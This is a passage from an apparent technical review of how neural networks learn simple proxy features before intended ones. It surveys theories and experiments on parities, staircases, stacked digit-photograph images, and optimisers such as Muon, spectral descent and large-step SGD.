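Belrose and colleagues found complementary evidence in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They generated data that matched the low-order statistics of the training set but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these data well early in training but lost the ability later. This shows that higher-order statistics come to matter, but not that the networks stop using the class means. Bardone and colleagues found that diffusion models trained on images also learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones.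 In a position paper on training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar progression in language models, whose predictions track the frequencies of single tokens first, then pairs, then triples.

In the running example, this conjecture and multi-index theory both predict that the network learns the proxy first. The average of x₃ is +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, so the proxy appears in the means. The XOR appears only in the covariance of x₁ and x₂, which is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. But the conjecture predicts only the order in which the network learns features, not how long each stage lasts, whether a proxy in the means delays learning of a feature in the covariances, or whether the proxy persists.

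It also leaves open which part of a high-order statistic the network uses. Networks trained on the two sets of generated images matched each other for much longer than they would have if every third-order cumulant mattered. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant is relevant at a given stage. Based on multi-index theory, a natural candidate is the part that lies along the few directions the neurons have learned.

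According to another theory, spectral bias, networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Biderman and colleagues note that neither this bias nor the bias toward low-order patterns is a simple generalisation of the other. They suggest that networks may just learn the patterns that occur most often, and that natural data may happen to contain many low-order and low-frequency ones.

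### Description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, we can first send a rule and then the corrections it needs. The total cost in bits is

length of the rule + N × (extra bits per label)

The rule is encoded only once, but the corrections for its mistakes add up as the data grows. A short rule that makes mistakes therefore gives the shortest total description when there is little data, until there is enough data to justify a longer, more accurate rule.

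Suppose the proxy rule takes 100 bits and the intended rule takes 2,000. Correcting the proxy costs h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per label, and the intended rule needs no corrections. The intended rule becomes cheaper when N exceeds 1,900/h(ρ):

| ρ | Extra bits per label | Examples needed for the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (no useful proxy) | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 4,050 |
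| 0.01 | 0.08 | 23,500 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

(In the first row, the alternative is to guess, which needs no rule.) So the theory predicts a kind of slowdown, measured in dataset size. Going from ρ = 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the examples needed by about 6 here, compared with about 9 in the gradient calculation for online SGD.

In practice, nobody can compute the length of a rule's shortest description, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by training a network on data in which only one feature was informative, then adding up its excess loss as the dataset grew. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts which feature a network will use when both are present, given how hard each is to learn on its own, but doesn't explain why a feature is hard to learn.

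One test of the prediction used a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one scenario, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time and its shape always did. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape.

In the second scenario, more data made the networks less robust, because the proxy was harder to learn than the intended feature, shape, but predicted the labels better. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour had opposite meanings in two equally common environments, so it was useless by itself. A column of pixels at the edge of the image identified the environment, with 50 arbitrary patterns for each. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. The networks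 relied on shape when they had moderate amounts of data, but switched to the patterns and colour when they had more.

Across many versions of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. That is strong support, although all the networks were small and each candidate rule used separate features. Real networks also changed over gradually, whereas the idealised learner drops the old feature at once. (Singular learning theory also weighs fit against complexity, but it measures complexity differently.)

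Multi-index theory describes learning over a single training run. The compression theory compares finished networks trained on datasets of different sizes, so it does not directly predict which feature a network learns first during training.

### Minimum degree when nothing contradicts the proxy

When ρ = 0, the training data can't tell us which feature is the intended one. In the running example, x₃ would equal −x₁x₂ on every training example, and so would any mixture

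c·x₃ − (1 − c)·x₁x₂

All of these fit the data perfectly. They differ only on the half of the possible inputs that never occur in training, where x₃ has the opposite sign.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) predicts that the network will learn the fit with the lowest degree. More exactly, this fit has the smallest possible squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on. In this example, that means c = 1, so the network would output x₃ and get every unseen input wrong.

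They proved this for **random features models**, which are two-layer networks whose hidden neurons stay at their random starting values. Gradient descent from zero then finds the fit with the smallest output weights. A product of k coordinates is only faintly present in random neurons, and the squared size of the output weights needed to produce it grows like dᵏ. Ignoring constants, the mixture above costs

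c²d + (1 − c)²d²

which is smallest at c = d/(d + 1), or 0.99 for 100 coordinates. The proof requires a large d, a target that depends on only a few coordinates, and a suitable activation function. With ReLU the preference is weaker, because products of three coordinates cost about as much as products of four.

The prediction also held for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in experiments with 15 inputs of ±1. One target was x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, and all the training data had x₀x₁x₂ = 1, so the product of any two of these inputs equalled the third. The transformer learned almost exactly x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. Ordinary multi-layer networks showed the same tendency less cleanly, and very large step sizes also weakened it.

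The cost argument suggests that a feature's degree matters only because higher-degree features usually need larger weights. If x₃ took the values ±0.05 instead of ±1, its cost would rise 400-fold, from 100 to 40,000, while the XOR's would stay at 10,000. The lowest-cost mixture would then be 80% XOR. A higher-degree feature should therefore be preferred over a proxy whose values are small enough.

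Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the rule often breaks down when inputs take more than two values. They trained a transformer to compute x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 and 1, using only examples in which x₁ or x₂ was 1. On those examples the product equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has degree 1. The transformer instead learned a polynomial of degree 4, approximately

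½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

| Unseen input (x₁, x₂) | Correct answer | Lowest-degree fit | Polynomial learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Pushkin and colleagues correctly present this as a failure of the minimum-degree rule. But for these inputs the polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so the transformer still seems to have found a simple rule, although the rule doesn't look simple when written as a polynomial.

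The rule also holds for random features models when the random weights are small enough and the activation is a suitable polynomial, or when the inputs are complex roots of unity, which generalise ±1. A transformer followed it too, ignoring an input that was always 1 in training when the correct answer was a constant. But features made of pixels or words have no obvious degree, so the rule makes no clear prediction about most real proxies.

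### Where the theories disagree

Most of these theories agree that x₃ comes before the XOR in the running example, so that example can't decide between them. These cases could:

| Case | One prediction | A conflicting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and intended feature are both single coordinates, and the proxy is three times larger | Leap and order of statistics: no preference | Eigenvalues: proxy first |
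| The proxy appears in the class means, and the intended feature appears only in the covariances but has much higher variance | Order of statistics: proxy first | Eigenvalues: the intended feature can come first |
| A staircase of four coordinates competes with a product of three others | Leap: staircase first (d examples against d²) | Fixed kernel: the product before the full staircase (d³ against d⁴) |
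| ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | Fading gradient: the intended feature needs about 9 times as many examples | Description length: about 6 times as many |
| The network has learned a noise-free intended feature, and ρ is between 0 and ½ | Linear model with squared error, and description length: the proxy disappears | Logistic loss: the proxy stays, at about half its original strength |
| ρ = 0, d = 100 and the proxy is a very faint single coordinate | Minimum degree: the network uses the proxy | Smallest weights: the network relies mostly on the XOR |

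## Controlled experiments with constructed features

Researchers who build both features themselves know how complex each one is and how often the proxy agrees with the label. They can also train the same network with ρ = ½ as the control needed to test for slowdown. This is harder with photographs because there is no agreed way to compare the complexity of a bird's outline with that of a lake.

### Parities and staircases

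Qiu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. They trained their standard network, which has two layers and 100 hidden neurons, with online SGD on the logistic loss. One group of ±1 coordinates determines the intended feature, a separate group determines the proxy, and the remaining coordinates are irrelevant. The main runs used ρ = 0.1.

The experiments used two families of features. In the first, both features are parities, of degree 4 for the proxy and degree 10 for the intended feature. In the second, both are **threshold staircases**, of degrees 7 and 14 respectively. A threshold staircase adds up the terms of a staircase function, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + …, and equals +1 if the total is zero or more and −1 otherwise. A network can learn it one coordinate at a time, which it cannot do with a parity.

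In the experiments with parities, the network's answers clearly came to match the proxy first. It learned the intended feature later, in a sudden jump.

With the staircases, the network learned both features at the same time. It learned the low-degree terms of each before the high-degree terms, and there was no early period when it learned only the proxy. The correlations between the coordinates and the label may explain this. The terms of a staircase are independent coin flips, so a threshold staircase is a majority vote among them. The product of the label and the first coordinate of the degree-14 staircase averages 0.21. For the degree-7 proxy, the average is 0.31, or 0.25 after multiplying by 1 − 2ρ. The initial gradient signal for the proxy is therefore only about 1.2 times as strong. For the two parities, Qiu and colleagues' formula for the first gradient step gives a ratio of about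 16 (using 21 coordinates, because the formula needs an odd number and their inputs had 20).

So networks don't always learn a simpler proxy first in any useful sense. This is a problem for debiasing methods that look for minority examples among the mistakes a network makes early in training, and those methods did badly on the harder staircases.

### How much the proxy slows learning

Qiu and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times and compared the learning times with those at ρ = ½. Simpler proxies caused longer delays, but even a proxy almost as complex as the intended feature caused a substantial delay.

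The effect of a simple proxy was especially clear with the staircases, where results varied little from run to run. These experiments show that a proxy can slow the learning of the intended feature even when the network doesn't learn the proxy first, although the two claims usually go together.

Learning time hardly changed until the proxy agreed with the label on about 80% of examples, then rose steeply. Parities became much slower to learn above 90%. Qiu and colleagues attribute this apparent threshold partly to the first gradient step, which a weak proxy may not dominate, and partly to proxy neurons becoming harder to unlearn as the correlation strengthens.

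The first gradient step can't explain the jump for the degree-4 and degree-10 parities. By their own formula, with 21 coordinates, that proxy wins the first gradient step once it agrees with the label on about 52% of examples. A simpler explanation is that there is no threshold. The factor 4ρ(1 − ρ), by which a fitted proxy shrinks the gradient, already produces a curve that is flat at first and then steep:

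| Proxy agrees with label | ρ | Slowdown predicted from the gradient | Proxy strength predicted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.04 times | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.6 times | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.8 times | 1.10 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5.3 times | 1.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 25 times | 2.30 |

(The last column is ½ log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the strength that the proxy approaches in the output as the intended feature grows strong.)

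In these experiments, a strong proxy delayed learning of the intended feature. The network still fitted that feature perfectly in the end, even when the proxy agreed with the label on 99% of examples.

That result depends on a constant supply of fresh examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples instead, many of the parity runs ended with a low correlation with the intended feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. They also built two harder tests in which the proxy was closer in difficulty to the intended feature. In one, the network learned from 60,000 staircase examples. In the other, it saw two stacked photographs, one of a cat or dog, which determined the label, and one of a car or truck, which served as the proxy. Converting their correlations into accuracy on balanced data gives:

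| Intended feature | Proxy | ρ | Accuracy after training at ρ = ½ | Accuracy after training with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase of degree 14 | Staircase of degree 10 | 0.1 | 88% | 78% |
| Cat or dog | Car or truck | 0.05 | 85% | 69% |

These are large losses from proxies that are themselves hard to learn. With a limited dataset, a delay can turn into a permanent loss.

### What remains of the proxy

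Qiu and colleagues' basic measure can't show whether the proxy persists in a network that gets every answer right. It uses only the sign of the output, so the correlation with the proxy is then zero by definition. They also looked at the weights and at how well a refitted last layer could recover the proxy.

The neurons in their two-layer networks had split into two sets. Proxy neurons kept large weights on the proxy's coordinates throughout training. The neurons that eventually learned the intended feature were those whose proxy weights had not grown sharply at the start. Their lemma about proxy neurons predicts this pattern, and LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split with the XOR. In a four-layer network trained on staircases, the split extended across layers, and neurons in each set took input mainly from neurons of the same set in the layer below.

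When the correlation was strong, the proxy neurons remained long after the network had learned the intended feature, even with a penalty on large weights. The last layer also continued to use them, with an average weight of 0.97 on proxy neurons and 1.53 on the others in the parity task, and 0.77 and 1.38 in the staircase task. Refitting the last layer on balanced data reduced the average weight on proxy neurons to 0.01 in both tasks, so the network had not needed those neurons to answer correctly.

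When the proxy agreed with the label on only about 60% of examples, the total weight on proxy neurons fell as the network learned the intended feature, and the proxy became harder to decode. This fits the last column of the table above, where the proxy's predicted strength at 60% agreement is less than a fifth of its predicted strength at 90%. But that calculation covers only the output, so it doesn't explain why the proxy also weakened in the hidden layer.

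### From coordinates to pictures

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same split in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on stacked pictures. They refitted the last layer once to predict the intended feature and once to predict the proxy. The first classifier relied on 86 neurons and the second on 81, but they shared only 5. Removing those 5 hardly changed either classifier's score.

This is weaker evidence than the parity experiments, because a refitted last layer shows which neurons are useful for each feature rather than how those neurons developed. Each feature also had its own half of the picture, which makes the features easier to separate.

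The experiments with pictures also compared random starting weights with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The intended feature was car or truck, and the proxies, from easiest to hardest, were the digits 0 or 1, the digits 7 or 9, and dresses or coats. The network that started from random weights ended up doing better when the proxy was harder, as with the staircases. The pretrained network was much less sensitive to both the difficulty and the strength of the proxy, and its answers never became strongly correlated with the proxy.

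A pretrained network already has good features for cars and trucks before it sees any of these examples, so learning the task partly means choosing among existing features. Theories about how gradient descent finds directions from random weights may therefore explain little about the order in which a pretrained network starts using its features.

In natural text, unlike in these experiments, the proxy and the intended feature can share the same words. Qiu and colleagues point out, for example, that removing a negative word can change a sentence's meaning. Human annotators also find some labels in text benchmarks ambiguous, so there may be no rule that the network can fit perfectly. An experiment in which each feature has its own coordinates cannot show whether separate proxy neurons would form on such data, or whether learning the proxy would help the network learn the intended feature.

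### Predictivity and availability

A proxy can also have an advantage because it is more prominent in the input, even if it is no simpler. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), separated two properties of a feature. **Predictivity** is how often the feature indicates the right label, which for a proxy is 1 − ρ. **Availability** covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. (Lim and colleagues later gave both terms definitions based on the kernel.)

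Their generator builds each example as follows:

1. It picks a label, +1 or −1.
2. It draws two numbers, one for each feature, from bell curves with variance 1. The average of each number has the same sign as the label, and its distance from zero sets the feature's predictivity. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.
3. It multiplies each number by an **amplification** factor and places the result along that feature's own random direction in a 100-dimensional space.
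4. It adds the two vectors to form the input.

Amplifying a feature makes it more available. The generator can also hide a feature by passing it through several layers of a random network, which the researchers call **nesting**.

They scored a network's reliance on each feature by testing the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. The score runs from −1 for a network that uses only the intended feature to +1 for one that uses only the proxy. They then subtracted the score of the best possible classifier to get the network's **shortcut bias**. They did this because the intended feature in these experiments is right only 90% of the time, so the best classifier may also use the proxy a little.

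When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the best classifier would use them equally, but networks relied more heavily on the more available one. With the proxy's predictivity lowered to 0.85 and its amplification set to 64 times that of the intended feature, an eight-layer network trained on 3,200 examples had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

In this example, the proxy gained far too much influence but did not dominate. The generator's settings put the best classifier's score at about −0.67, so the network's own score was about −0.14. The network used the two features almost equally, when it should have relied mostly on the intended one.

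The bias also reduced the network's accuracy very little. The best classifier would be right 90.7% of the time, and a straight decision boundary with the network's score would be right 90.2%, a difference of about 18 of the 3,200 training examples. Training puts little pressure on a network to correct a bias that causes so few extra mistakes.

Shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with ReLU or tanh neurons than in linear networks, which came close to the best classifier. This fits the two-input example from the eigenvalue theory, where the linear model also ended at the best linear rule.

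Hermann and colleagues also offer a kernel calculation in which ReLU networks are biased toward the more available feature and linear networks are not. The claim about linear networks is unconvincing. They assume that each class forms a tight cluster, which leaves the linear kernel with only one eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature then multiplies the prediction by a constant, and their measure of sensitivity ignores constants, so the measured sensitivity has to be zero. Yet in the same calculation, each feature's weight in the prediction is proportional to the square of its amplification, so with a ratio of 64, the linear network would rely almost entirely on the proxy.

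The experiments with pictures are easier to interpret. Each picture contained a circle and a square placed at random. The circle's colour encoded the proxy, and the square's colour encoded the intended feature. Reading one colour is no more complex than reading the other, so neither leap complexity nor degree predicts a preference. A ResNet-18 nevertheless favoured the circle as its area grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even though it was less predictive than the square's.

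These results support the eigenvalue theory's claim that size matters when two features are equally simple. The researchers measured reliance only in the trained network, so they did not test the order of learning or slowdown. The standard runs lasted 100 epochs, and more training might have removed some of the bias.

Availability is also difficult to apply to natural images. Researchers set it in the generator before training starts, but in a photograph, the usual evidence that a background is highly available is that networks use it more than its predictivity warrants. This is circular, because availability is supposed to explain that overuse. To avoid the circularity, researchers have to change the photograph, for example by enlarging the bird, and check whether the network's reliance changes too.

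### Digits stacked on photographs

The best-known constructed dataset has no contradicting examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made 50,000 training images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit 0 with cars and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks, so either half of an image was enough to identify its class.

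Replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image showed which half a network used. The accuracy of four standard image networks fell to chance when the digits were replaced. Replacing the photographs had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks could therefore learn the photographs but did not rely on them. This is strong evidence of blocking, which the theory predicts at ρ = 0. At that value, however, nothing in the training data identifies the photograph as the intended feature.

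A less famous experiment in the same paper is more informative about ordinary proxies. Its inputs had 50 coordinates. The first was a simple proxy that a single cut-off could turn into a label, with the right answer on 95% of examples. Each of the others predicted the label perfectly but was harder to use, because the two classes alternated along it in seven bands. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks and chose the best settings for each from a search over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay:

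| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| New examples | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| New examples with the proxy shuffled | About 50% |
| New examples, after training without the proxy | 100% |

The last row is the control, and it shows that these networks could learn the banded coordinates from the same number of examples, though they never did when the proxy was present. The gap between the first two rows suggests that memorisation was the reason. The proxy alone gets only 95% of the training examples right, so the networks must have memorised most of the exceptions, which would have removed most of the training signal for the better rule.

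This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues' result that networks eventually learn the intended feature even at ρ = 0.01. The results probably differ because their successful networks were trained on new exceptions in every batch, whereas these networks were trained on the same ones repeatedly. The two experiments also used different kinds of features, so a clean test would require training the same network on one task, once with new exceptions and once with repeated ones.

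Shah and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network learns a simple linear coordinate and makes almost no use of a three-band coordinate, even when each predicts the label perfectly. The proof covers a fixed number of training steps and uses the hinge loss, under which an example stops affecting training once the network classifies it correctly by a large enough margin. In their experiments, two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, still left the networks insensitive to the complex features.

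Longer training doesn't seem to help. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), networks trained on similar digit-photograph pairs, labelled by the photograph, relied mainly on the digit. Their accuracy outside the training distribution did not rise late in training.

### Getting networks to use the photograph

Several researchers have since tried to make networks use both halves. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) tested a penalty on a ten-class version of the dataset. The penalty encourages a network to produce outputs from which its hidden features can be reconstructed, so that it does not discard the harder ones.

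Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, took a different approach, which needs no information about which half is the proxy. It works in rounds:

1. Train a four-layer fully connected network on the stacked images for 2,000 epochs.
2. For each weight matrix, store the three input directions that the matrix amplifies most. (These are its top singular vectors.)
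3. Restart from new random weights. At every step, remove any part of the weights and gradients that lies along a stored direction.
4. Store three more directions from the new network, and repeat.

The idea is that a network's most amplified directions contain the features it relies on most, so blocking them forces the next network to learn others. To measure the result, Yunis swapped the digits between classes while keeping the labels fixed, then did the same with the photographs. A network that uses only the digits misclassifies every image in the first test, and its predictions don't change in the second.

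| Test | First rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Error with digits swapped | Nearly 100% | Below 50% |
| Error with photographs swapped | Near 0% | Above 70% |

So the later networks relied mainly on the photographs. In the first round, the top two stored directions of the first layer were recognisable digit detectors. Later directions detected finer and finer curves in the digits, and the networks used the photographs only when little of the digit remained usable.

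This result changes how we should read the 2020 experiment, because it shows that even a simple network trained by gradient descent can come to rely on the photographs while the digits are still in the image. In ordinary training, the network relies on the digits instead because they are easier to learn. But the method works by training a series of networks until one has lost access to the digits, rather than by removing persistence from a single network.

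As the networks came to depend on the harder feature, their error on new images rose, though training error stayed close to zero in every round. Choosing which round to keep also requires knowing which feature is the intended one.

The effect of blocking depended on how it was done. Treating each matrix as one long list of numbers and blocking that single direction had almost no effect, because in such a large space a network can easily avoid one direction without changing what it computes. Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively more weight to weaker directions, did not get the network to use the photographs either.

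Yunis also tested whether the hidden layers contained more information about the photographs in later rounds. A linear probe on the middle layers of five networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones. This is weak evidence that the later networks represented the photographs better, because the late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points and a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 69% right. The swapping tests are more convincing because they measure which information the networks use.

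The method did not work on larger networks trained on natural images. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18s on ImageNet and used their combined features to classify a different set of photographs. Groups trained with blocked directions scored 30.4%, only slightly better than the 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Internal representations were also about as similar within the blocked groups as within the ordinary ones. Yunis suspects that the networks relearned the same features in rearranged form. A series of networks can exhaust the few directions that a digit detector occupies in one half of an image, but a feature of a natural photograph may have many equivalent forms, so blocking one leaves the others available.

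## Experiments that change the optimiser, step size or activation function

Most of the theorems and experiments so far use gradient descent and ReLU neurons. Some other training methods change the order in which a network learns features, so the data alone doesn't determine that order. Others mainly change how much of the proxy remains.

### One direction at a time or all at once

The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix, which can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength called a **singular value**. Gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the strongest directions. **Muon**, an optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, averages recent gradients and then sets every non-zero singular value to about 1, so it moves the weights about equally far along each of the corresponding directions. **Spectral descent** is Muon without the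 averaging.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared spectral descent with gradient descent on a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. With two layers, uncorrelated inputs and tiny starting weights that line up with the target's directions, each singular value σ of the network grows separately toward its target s:

gradient descent: rate of σ = 2σ(s − σ)

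spectral descent: σ = t², until it reaches s

A direction's growth rate under gradient descent depends on its strength, so the network learns strong directions first, with a plateau before each new one. Spectral descent grows all directions at the same rate, so the weakest finishes first. Suppose the target has two directions with strengths 4 and 1, and both singular values start at 0.0001. When gradient descent has learned 95% of the strong direction, it has learned 0.3% of the weak one. With spectral descent, the strong direction is a quarter learned when the weak one is finished.

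Because the inputs are uncorrelated, neither direction can serve as a proxy for the other. The result therefore shows the order in which the network learns them, but not whether a proxy would slow learning.

### When losing the order helps and when it hurts

Dragutinović and colleagues tested real proxies by adding one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a location that identified the digit. They trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs with each optimiser, using batches of 64 and the best step size from a search. They then gave each trained network images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

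The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape first and still relied more on shape than on the pixel at the end, even though a single pixel is about as simple as an image feature can be. The network trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on shape. Both networks represented both features, since a linear probe could recover each one perfectly, but the optimiser changed which feature the network used.

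This is probably because a digit covers many pixels and is therefore the stronger feature, as in the eigenvalue theory. When the researchers made the extra pixel brighter, Muon became the better optimiser. Whether learning strong features first helps or hurts depends on whether the intended feature is stronger than the proxy. Dragutinović and colleagues use this to explain why Muon did best in an earlier experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, where the proxy was dominant and appeared in 99% of the examples.

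The comparison across brightness levels uses each network's peak accuracy on images without the pixel. To get that accuracy in practice, one would need such images to decide when to stop training. The pixel also never contradicted the label, even in two further versions where 5% or 10% of the images had no pixel, so ρ was effectively zero throughout.

Two other experiments tested whether networks learn a shared rule when there is no proxy. In the first, a linear network received four items from any of seven input sources and had to produce the matching vector at any of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. SGD learned a mapping that also worked for the other 35, but spectral descent memorised the 14. Under gradient descent, a route that many combinations share grows fastest because it receives gradient from all of them, and spectral descent removes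 that advantage.

In the second, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, but not with Muon, it then handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2. This result is fragile, because the network trained with SGD also failed on the unseen step when the researchers switched to the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the usual fully connected layers, all of which are standard in language models.

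### Noise from small batches

If learning in sequence helps networks find general rules, Muon's strong performance in practice is puzzling. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches restores sequential learning.

Along any one direction, spectral descent keeps the sign of the gradient and discards its size. Noise sometimes flips that sign, and it flips a small gradient more often than a large one. Averaged over many steps, the size therefore matters again. For two directions with gradients of 0.1 and 0.4 and Gaussian noise, the average steps are:

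| Standard deviation of the noise | Average step, gradient 0.1 | Average step, gradient 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 3.9 |

With strong noise, the average step is almost proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz proved that in a linear network with L layers, a singular value then grows at a rate proportional to σ^(1−1/L)(s − σ). The proof assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and shrinks as the loss falls. Applying their equations to the two directions from before gives:

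| Method | Share of the weak direction learned when the strong one reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 2 layers | 0.3% |
| Spectral descent, no noise, 2 layers | 100% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 2 layers | 64% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 20 layers | 0.7% |

So noise alone gives only a weak ordering in a two-layer network, and depth is needed for a clear one.

The ordering in their main experiment was much clearer than this theory predicts for two layers. They trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce a 10 × 10 matrix with five non-zero singular values, using 2,000 data points and 50,000 steps of size 0.01. Spectral descent learned the five directions in parallel when each step used all the data, but in sequence when each step used one example. The result also held with momentum and at other step sizes.

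Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that real batch noise, which is concentrated in a few directions, may explain the difference. A batch of one is also a special case, because the gradient from a single example has only one non-zero singular value. Spectral descent then has nothing to equalise and just rescales the step. The experiment shows that the order returns with a batch of one, but not how small a batch must be in general.

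Their evidence from larger models is indirect. They measured **effective rank**, roughly the number of directions over which a layer's weights are spread, at the end of training. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix that controls attention rose by about 42% as the batch grew from 256 to 6,144. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they scaled up the step size to match. Larger batches also meant fewer training steps, which could itself affect the rank. A low final rank is consistent with learning in sequence but doesn't show that it happened. None of these tasks had a known proxy feature.

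In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with Muon favoured the pixel with batches of 64, and networks trained with spectral descent memorised the 14 combinations with batches of 14. These results suggest that moderately small batches do not always prevent these outcomes. Repeating the pixel experiment at several batch sizes would show whether gradient noise changes which feature the network relies on.

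### Large steps and the minority examples

Step size also matters under ordinary SGD. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at a range of constant step sizes until they classified every training example correctly. They then tested them on data where the proxy was unrelated to the label. Larger steps generally gave higher accuracy:

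| Intended feature and proxy | Network | ρ | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex parity, simple parity | Fully connected | 0.1 | 55% | 86% |
| Moon or star, location | Fully connected | 0.1 | 74% | 81% |
| Digit shape, colour | Fully connected | 0.025 | 73% | 76% |
| Digit shape, colour | ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 56% | 86% |
| Dim digit, bright digit | ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 42% | 96% |
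| Photograph, digit | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 26% | 48% |

For a pretrained transformer on the celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy ranged from 41% to 48%.

Some of the gain may have nothing to do with proxies, because larger steps also improve accuracy on ordinary image tasks and these experiments had no control in which the proxy was uncorrelated with the label. A general improvement in accuracy is unlikely to explain the gain on the two-digit task, because standard networks classify plain handwritten digits almost perfectly at a wide range of step sizes.

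Momentum and batch size also have this effect and, like step size, change how large or noisy the updates are. On the coloured digits, a ResNet-18 reached 92.2% at the best step size, 91.2% at the best momentum and 90.3% at the best batch size. Combining large steps with a penalty on large weights gave 94.3%.

Barsbey and colleagues don't think that large steps change the order. Citing Yang and colleagues' theorem about early training, they accept that the network learns the proxy first at any step size. They propose that the difference comes afterwards:

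1. Large steps quickly make the weights and outputs large, so the network becomes very confident in the proxy's answers.
2. The loss on majority examples almost disappears, while the loss on minority examples grows.
3. Minority examples then dominate the gradient, and a large update disrupts the neurons that carry the proxy.
4. With small steps, the network avoids this disruption and can keep those neurons while it memorises the minority examples.

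Qiu and colleagues' calculation helps to show what such an update would do in the running example. Suppose the network outputs kx₃ and ρ = 0.1. Under the logistic loss:

| k | Minority examples' share of the push | Net push on the proxy's strength | Push toward the XOR, relative to no proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +0.40 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 94% | −0.09 | 0.21 |

The last column is for neurons with no weight on x₃. With small steps, k settles at 2.2. Large steps can carry k past that point, and the minority examples then push the proxy back down. But the push toward the XOR is weaker at k = 5 than at k = 2.2, so overconfidence doesn't directly help the network learn the intended feature. It could help only by shrinking the proxy, after which the push toward the XOR recovers. This supports the idea that large updates reset proxy neurons, rather than the simpler idea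 that they give extra weight to the intended feature.

The direct evidence for resetting is suggestive. Across runs, accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits with large steps, nearly all the neurons that responded mainly to shape after about 10 steps still did so at the end, while those that responded mainly to colour often changed. In a smaller network, individual neurons came to rely more on colour until a large update reversed the change. The researchers presume that minority examples caused these updates but did not test this, for example by capping the gradient from those examples.

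Large steps don't always work. Shah and colleagues searched over step sizes too, and their networks still never used the banded coordinates.

### Learned activation functions

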